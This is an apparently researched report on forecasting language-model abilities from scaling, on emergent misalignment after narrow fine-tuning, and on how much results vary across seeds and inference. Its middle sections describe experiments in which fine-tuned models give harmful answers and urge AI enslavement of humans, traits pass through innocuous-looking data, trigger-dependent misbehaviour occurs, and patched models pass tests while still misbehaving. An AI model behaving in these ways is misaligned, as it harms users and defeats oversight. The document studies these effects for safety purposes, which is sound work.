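### From loss to tasks

Users care more about how well a model performs tasks than about its loss, so developers would like to extrapolate task scores in the same way. This would be simplest if scores followed a smooth curve as loss fell. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that scores on 18 of the tasks (39%) were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.

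Scores on the other 28 tasks did not scale predictably. Some tasks showed *sudden* scaling, in which scores stay near chance until the loss falls to a certain level and then climb quickly. Others showed *inverse* scaling, in which scores fall as models get better at predicting text. On some tasks the scores changed direction, as in *U-shaped* scaling, where they fall and then recover. The rest were too noisy to extrapolate or had no trend. Sudden and U-shaped scaling are the hardest to forecast, because small models can follow one curve perfectly while the large model follows another.

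The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks and depends on what counts as a close fit, so it is not a general rate of success. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and three behaved differently. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Some irregular scaling therefore results from how the experiment was done, and better experiments might reduce it.

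Still, a developer can't tell beforehand which tasks will be predictable. Even the comparison between two training datasets can reverse depending on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one web dataset seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code. A standard that required developers to choose the dataset with the better curve would have to specify which text to measure loss on, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

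### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Some sudden jumps in performance may come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that an improvement can be sudden on one metric and smooth on another (summarised in Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right 60% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. This rises to 2.8% at 70% per token, 11% at 80% and 35% at 90%. The score per token rises in equal steps, but the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, so a developer who recorded only whole answers would see what looks like a sudden new ability.

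In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), one model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, but its loss on the correct answers kept falling along a predictable curve. So the model was improving in a way that the percentage of correct answers did not show.

Changing the metric doesn't always remove the jumps, though. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite research by Zhao and colleagues in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent". A smooth metric also may not be the one that matters. A customer who asks the retailer's assistant for the refund deadline needs the whole date to be right, not just most of its tokens. Someone therefore has to convert the smooth measure back into the rate of correct answers, which is easy in the ten-token example only because the errors are independent. The conversion is harder on a multiple-choice test, because the score also depends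 on how much probability the model assigns to each wrong option. Developers can use smooth metrics to better monitor progress towards an ability, but they can't tell from these metrics alone when the ability will be good enough to use or dangerous enough to restrict.

### Equal loss, equal capability

An easier question is whether two models with the same loss will have the same abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that they largely do if they were pretrained on the same data. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single curve. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved.

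Changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly. Switching to a very different architecture or changing how the software splits text into tokens had little effect. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect.

This is consistent with the irregular tasks. Models with equal loss have roughly equal ability, but developers can't infer from this what ability a lower loss will bring, because two models with the same loss can both be just short of a sudden jump in ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues conclude that a developer comparing architectures can use loss alone as long as the data stays the same, because the architecture that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the matching abilities. Once the data changes, they say, small experiments have limited power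 to predict large ones.

The finding has two more limits: the researchers measured the loss on correct answers, which is a stand-in for test scores, and they studied pretraining. The match can break down after reinforcement learning, as in Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which is one reason people dispute whether limits on AI should be based on perplexity. Loss is also a poor guide to some behaviour. Hoffmann and colleagues scored 25,000 unprompted passages from Chinchilla for toxic language. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, so the much better model was no less toxic.

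Architecture seems to matter least for what a model can do at a given loss, so there is little reason for design standards to prescribe it on those grounds. Data matters most, but small experiments predict its effects least well. The retailer's decisions are nearly all about data. It cannot safely choose between two companies' base models by comparing their losses, because the companies almost certainly used different text. The scaling laws also do not cover what happens when the retailer adds its own transcripts.

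### Newer ways to forecast scores

Two papers from 2026 try to forecast task scores without assuming that loss determines them. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after fine-tuning. They collected results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six benchmarks, fitted an S-shaped boundary intended to have 98% of models below it. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, for example, the boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

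They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, new models kept scoring above it, because developers were getting better at training for mathematics with the same compute. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute. The periods were mostly three months long, and the test covered only amounts of compute that already appeared in the earlier data.

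A boundary of this kind could help a regulator decide which models need testing, although it does not predict how any particular model will score, since most models fall below it. If a model was trained with enough compute to reach a worrying score in some ability after someone else fine-tunes it, a process standard could require tests for that ability before release. The regulator would have to refit the boundary regularly, particularly for skills such as mathematics.

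In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a neural network trained on the histories of 144 training runs. In the tests, they gave it the first 20% of each new run and had it predict scores on 66 tasks for the rest. The network also uses the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual tokens, which an average loss hides. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for conventional S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. The network's stated ranges were also about right, since those meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%.

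The errors ranged from about half a point on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely ending to a passage, to more than five points on BoolQ. When the researchers used the network to predict which of two training set-ups would finish with the better score, it was right 76.6% of the time. They report about 64% for the conventional curves, and guessing would give 50%. That accuracy would be useful for deciding which run to continue, but it is a weak basis for forbidding the set-up predicted to lose. The method also needs some results from the run itself before it can forecast the rest, so it is better suited to monitoring training than to choosing data beforehand.

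### Forecasts of agents

Forecasts for a future date are harder, because they have to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. In an earlier exercise, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla beat that in March 2022, largely because DeepMind had found a better way to divide the same compute between model size and training data.

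In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the performance of *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from its release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. When they tested this method on past models and ordinary benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from training compute, instead of from the date and rating, gave an error of about 12 points.

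The researchers forecast that in January 2026, agents with a simple set-up would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and agents with the best tools and prompts would score 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast and within the method's usual error. The researchers had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because their method did not account for models that spend more computation on each answer.

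The gap between the two forecasts matters more for a standard than the size of the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired about 33% of the faults with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up they knew of. A performance standard for agents therefore has to specify the tools and prompts as well as the model, because a different set-up could change whether a developer passes, even with the same model.

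Forecasts of when an agent will reach a given level can be too uncertain to plan around. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A rule that took effect on a forecast date could therefore come years too early or too late. Tying the rule to a measured score instead would avoid that problem, provided that developers tested often enough to notice when an agent reached it.

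## Experiments in which narrow training changed behaviour broadly

The retailer's main decision is which examples to fine-tune its assistant on. Several experiments since 2025 have shown that fine-tuning a model on one kind of work can change its behaviour well beyond that work. Before then, a developer could reasonably expect the effects to be mostly limited to that work.

### The insecure-code experiment

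A team led by Jan Betley reported the first case of emergent misalignment in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans.

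To measure this, the team asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. But these rates depend on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

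The team also fine-tuned comparison models. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them, but did not make it broadly misaligned. The most informative comparison used equally insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class, and it did not produce similar misalignment either. The team therefore suspects that the intent implied by the answers matters, and not only their content. A design standard that banned insecure code from training data would ban the harmless dataset along with the harmful one.

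Whether a fine-tuned model misbehaves can also depend on the form of the question. GPT-4o models trained on number sequences from a model told to be evil misbehaved most when the test questions were laid out like the training examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuned model misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. The retailer's assistant could therefore behave well on general test questions and still misbehave on questions that look like the retailer's transcripts.

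### Data that look harmless

A dataset can pass a trait from one model to another even when nobody would find the trait by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model a system prompt that made it favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain number sequences from its output, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect. The researchers call this transfer of traits *subliminal learning*.

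Misalignment can spread in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the new model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models. Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems also spread misalignment, even after the team removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

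In the language-model experiments, the effect appeared reliably only when both models started from the same or closely matched parameters. A short calculation suggests why. If training moves the first model's parameters by a small step a, its output on any input changes by about g·a, where g lists how much the output changes with each parameter. A second model that starts from the same parameters and learns to copy this output moves in the direction (g·a)g. The dot product of that direction with a is (g·a)², which is never negative, so the second model moves partly in the first one's direction whatever the input was about. If the second model starts from different parameters, its g is different and the result no longer follows. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a single small step, though real fine-tuning takes many steps.

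Training on harmless content can also make a model misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models became misaligned after training on facts that were individually innocuous but together implied a certain kind of person. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated two experiments of this kind on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When they trained it on 5,000 exchanges about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, 5.88% of its coherent answers to Betley's eight questions were misaligned. When they instead trained it on 200 factual answers that mentioned things like manure and stool samples, 4.52% were misaligned. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

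Ordinary training data can also teach a model unintended habits without making it malicious. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers have published all the data they used to turn a Llama base model into an assistant. The part of the data that taught the model to push back on false premises included about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer rejecting the claim. The model learned to reject questions of that form even when the premise was true, and it denied, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

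Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model. Removing the 250 or so examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding similar questions about true inventions with correct answers. In every version the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. They also traced other habits to the data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and formal wording in a question made the model more likely to reply with code. The retailer's assistant could easily pick up a similar habit. If most transcripts that mention a birthday come from angry customers, it may learn to apologise whenever someone mentions a birthday.

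### How often the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the largest replication. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two random seeds for most comparisons. They collected more than a million responses. In their main test, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse, so they also trained a second copy of each model on secure code. They counted the effect only if the copy trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

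Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed the effect with both seeds. Three showed it with one seed, and seven never did. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67, including GPT-4o), though the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation. The result also depends heavily on the data. Fine-tuning 12 models on reckless medical advice made all 12 misaligned on the same test, partly because the test questions are about harm and safety, which is close to what the models learned from the advice.

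Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models trained on 13 datasets, using EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They removed items on the same subject as the training data, because bad medical advice from a model trained to give it isn't evidence of a broader change. For 12 of the datasets they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, and these comparison models hardly changed.

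They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. A rise from 10% to 55% gives 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. The models' average scores across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A developer who knew only that a dataset was flawed could therefore predict very little about its effect on a particular model.

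Model size did not explain the differences. This doesn't directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose consistent cases all had more than 200 billion parameters, because the largest model in EMERGE had 70 billion. But it means a rule exempting small models would be unsafe. Some of the spread may have other causes. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes, and the fine-tuning method may have applied to less of Qwen3.8 because of that model's unusual design. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure variation between seeds.

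EMERGE also shows that a single misalignment rate can miss other harmful changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18. The rate also depends on how the answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from one model trained on legal advice, and the misalignment rate was 27% or 42%, depending on whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score removed that difference, but changing the judge could still double the rate. A performance standard that limited the misalignment rate to, say, 5% would be almost meaningless unless it also specified the questions, the judge and the cut-off.

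Surface features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment within 40 examples and prevent the second round of risky advice from bringing it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Because they reproduced emergent misalignment, their result casts more doubt on the apparent correction than on the original effect.

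### A change of persona?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes what kind of speaker the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from careful, careless, kind and cruel people, and a model learns to write like all of them. An assistant that supplies insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. Fine-tuning on such answers may make the model write more like that kind of speaker on every subject. Researchers call such a consistent pattern of behaviour a *persona*.

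The comparison with code for a security class supports this account, since the code was equally insecure but implied a helpful speaker. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found further evidence in a model's internal activity. Before any harmful fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The differences in its internal activity between the two readings were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this component of the activity during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Adding the component to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

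This is strong evidence that the component matters, but weaker evidence about why the effects of narrow training spread. Removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the model may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned little from the data. Nadaf studied only one model. In that model, secretly insecure code did not produce more misaligned answers than the classroom version (1.8–5.2% against 4.5–8.0%), so the comparison that most suggested a persona did not replicate.

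*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tests the persona account's prediction that bad behaviour taught in a role will spread further when the role is closer to the model's usual one. The researchers gave a model a role, such as "Competitor", and first trained it to respond in that role much as it would by default. They then taught it bad behaviour in the role. The results matched the prediction in all nine conditions. For cheating on tasks under the Competitor role, a measure of how far the behaviour stayed confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

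A rival explanation, which Giordani (2025) argues for in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that fine-tuning wears away a model's existing safety training. This would explain why training on unusual but harmless preferences can do as much damage as training on some harmful data, and why Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. But lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found that insecure code, but not secure code, also misaligned a base model that had never had safety training. Both processes may be at work, with lost safety training accounting for some of the low rates of misalignment that follow training on harmless data.

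If personas matter most, the retailer should consider what kind of person would give the answers in its transcripts. But if erosion matters most, any unusual dataset is a risk, and the retailer should look for ways to preserve the safety training.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

If models learn how AI assistants behave from pretraining text, better examples in that text should improve their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For two of them, about 1% of the text was invented documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two options and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. They based the invented documents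 on one set of these dilemmas and kept a second set separate.

| Pretraining text | Dilemmas covered by the documents | Separate dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The benefit lasted through the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. When the system prompt called for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. General test scores fell by two to four points on average. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after the further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early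 exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

The good examples did not protect the model against emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned it on narrowly harmful data. A company that chooses a base model because it behaves well cannot assume the model will still behave well after fine-tuning. The evidence is limited because the models were small, the team trained each version only once, and multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for behaviour in conversation.

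### "Stop training early"

A design standard could tell developers to stop fine-tuning once the model has learned its task. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would work, because the broad misalignment and the coding skill did not develop in step in a way that offered a simple stopping point. Schreiber and Goldstein tested it directly by saving copies of each model during a run of about 40 steps. They looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure-code twin. They found the effect in seven runs:

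| Model | Seed | Last step before misalignment | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs (71%), the model had learned at least 90% of the task by then. But the safe stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36, and for Qwen3-235B it halved when only the seed changed, so a rule that set a fixed number of steps would fail. A workable rule would have to be a process standard that requires tests of saved copies of the model. A test of this size could also miss a small increase in bad answers, so "not significantly worse" does not mean equally safe.

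Early stopping did not work for models trained on medical advice. On average, they became misaligned after learning about 39% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. The retailer's case may be closer to this one, because misleading customers about refunds resembles general dishonesty more than a security hole in code does.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a reason to expect such failures. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering advice about one subject and measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates follow a formula:

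Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For each pair of subjects, α and β were roughly the same across models. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, the formula predicts that a model giving unsafe answers 90% of the time on the trained subject will give them 70% of the time on the other. To lower the second figure to 31%, the developer would have to accept only 50% on the trained subject. Training for less time, lowering the learning rate and increasing weight decay mostly moved models along this line, reducing the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

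Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reached a similar conclusion with risky financial advice. Misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell, and no learning-rate schedule they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same loss. However, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The subject of the data may explain the difference, since Mukherjee and colleagues did not train on code. Their largest model was also smaller than any in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect from code.

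Training only the last few layers of the network looks more promising. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained three late layers instead of three early ones, unsafe advice spread less steeply in 48 of 50 comparisons. The choice of layers made almost no difference to flattery, which spread to other subjects about as strongly as it appeared on the trained one. A standard based on the unsafe-advice result would not protect the retailer from an assistant that flatters everyone.

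The evidence for early stopping has a more basic gap. In these experiments, the "task" is writing insecure code or giving bad advice, whereas the retailer wants its assistant to learn good customer service from transcripts that contain some bad examples. The experiments don't show whether the assistant would learn the good lessons before the bad ones.

### "Screen out flawed data"

Screening training data works best when someone knows what to look for. Removing the false-premise examples from Tülu 3's data reduced the unwanted denials, and models trained on secure code did not develop the broad misalignment that insecure code caused. A rule against transcripts in which staff mislead customers is sensible for the same reason, and the retailer does not want its assistant to copy that behaviour anyway.

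But a dataset that looks clean can still cause misalignment. Number sequences passed it on even after careful filtering, and training on harmless tastes in art produced some too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on real chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated, but even the highest-rated caused some. If the retailer buys practice conversations written by an AI system, it should also ask which model wrote them and whether that model shares a starting point with its own. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety checks cover the origins of data and models as well as behaviour.

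A limit on the share of flawed examples would be hard to set. Betley and colleagues cite work in which insecure code caused emergent misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the data. But the 250 or so false-premise examples in Tülu 3's data were enough to teach a bad habit, though they were only about 0.03% of the total. These are different harms, so a limit that prevents one could easily miss the other.

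Murray and colleagues found the cause of Tülu 3's errors by searching its training data for patterns that matched them. That is easier than reading the data before training and guessing which patterns a model will pick up. A process standard could require developers to keep their training data so that they can run this search when something goes wrong. Researchers have not yet shown that an inspector given only a dataset could reliably find the dangerous parts, though some have tried to forecast the outcome of fine-tuning before it starts.

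### "Add benign data"

Adding good examples has worked better than screening alone. Adding questions about true inventions corrected Tülu 3's habit of denying them. In work that Betley and colleagues cite, mixing harmless examples with insecure code prevented broad misalignment, and a small amount of harmless training afterwards, even on a different subject, reduced misalignment that had already appeared. In pretraining, adding good portrayals of AI was more effective than filtering.

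The protection can fail to last or to extend to every situation. Good portrayals did not prevent emergent misalignment later. Rao and colleagues first saw a lasting cure, but it disappeared once they matched the lengths of the answers. Domingues and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which common remedies hid the problem without removing it. The treated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from their training. The retailer should therefore test a repaired assistant on questions that resemble the original bad transcripts.

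It is also unclear what to add and how much. The researchers could match the examples that corrected Tülu 3 closely to the fault because they already knew about it. A rule requiring a fixed share of "benign data" would not ensure such a match. Most of the experiments on broad misalignment used partly or wholly artificial datasets in which nearly every answer was bad. None of them tested a dataset like the retailer's, with a few thousand real conversations that are mostly good and occasionally misleading.

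## How much results vary with random seeds, prompts and settings

D'Amour and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein, found that two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave differently. The seed sets things like the order of the training examples, and nobody picks it for its effects, so the spread of results between seeds is a baseline for judging the effects of other choices. If a development choice changes a score by less than that spread, the developer can't tell from one run of each option whether the choice had an effect.

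### Training again with a different seed

How much pretraining results vary between random seeds depends heavily on the test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting values. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 0.12 points on HellaSwag and 1.75 points on HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems on which the average score was 11.9. *PolyPythias* (2025) also reports largely stable scores across fifty pretraining runs, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

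Changing the random seed can reverse the direction of some effects but not others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a first stage of training on artificial sequences raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Fine-tuning results can vary more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. After building several new datasets to improve its accuracy, they repeated one run with two other seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or method they had been trying to explain. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, at a typical length of 132 to 152 words. The retailer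 might likewise find that its assistant's accuracy varies between runs even when its tone stays the same.

Repeated reinforcement learning runs also agree in some studies but not in others. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, and the options being compared stayed in the same order. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same objective had effects on behaviour of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110.

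It is sometimes possible to predict whether a change will make a model more or less safe, but not by how much. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each pairing. Every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more harmful requests than the original had. In the most variable case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

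Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the sources of this variation. They trained 150 small models, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety training runs per pretraining run. They measured how often each model complied with requests designed to get round its safeguards. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. Comparing two datasets by testing one model from each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

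Processors' calculations are not exactly repeatable, so publishing the seed would not let someone else recreate the model. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the new models resembled the original only slightly more than models trained with other seeds did.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether dataset B gives better results than dataset A, and trains n models on each. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number required:

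n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference the developer wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

In the Greek experiment, σ was 4.4 points and the largest suspected effect was 6.3 points. The formula gives 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² ≈ 10.2, so the researchers would have needed 11 runs for each option, or 22 in all. An effect of 3.2 points would have required 40 runs for each option. With one run of each, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 1.96 × √2 × 4.4, or about 12 points.

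The same formula applied to Madaan and colleagues' models shows how much depends on the test:

| Test | σ, in points | Runs per option to detect 2 points | Runs per option to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, pretraining | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions), pretraining | 0.87 | 4 | 1 |
| HumanEval, pretraining | 1.75 | 17 | 3 |
| Greek reasoning, fine-tuning | 4.4 | 102 | 17 |

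These numbers are imprecise because three runs are too few to estimate σ well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put its 95% range at 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a difference of 6.3 points could take from 3 to about 400 runs. The formula also assumes that results scatter evenly, but two of their runs nearly agreed and the third collapsed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, concludes that developers have to estimate the spread separately for each setting. Its estimates of the number of runs needed ranged from 1 to 94, depending on the measure of fairness.

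Adding test questions doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, because it only measures the same few models more precisely. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), resampling the test problems suggested that one result lay between 0.46 and 0.79, but three training seeds gave results from 0.55 to 1.53. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) therefore counts each training run as a single observation. With five runs of each kind, there are 252 ways to split the ten results into two equal groups, so the probability that every result of one kind would beat every result of the other by chance is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs of each kind, the probability is 2/20, or 0.1, so this test can't meet the usual 5% threshold however large the difference is.

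### Asking the same model the same question twice

A finished model can also give different replies to identical requests. When a setting called the *temperature* is above zero, the software picks each next token at random, favouring the likelier ones. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. According to Chang and colleagues, a model refused in some runs but not in others for about a quarter of the requests, on average.

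At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the reply ought to be the same every time. Often it isn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the reason:

1. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
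2. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. For speed, the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes their order.
4. The probabilities of the tokens shift very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one can come out ahead.
5. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two replies can go separate ways from there.

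An AI company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of that software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software.

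Rounding can also affect test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 9 points on a small mathematics competition and 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones eliminated the variation on the competition.

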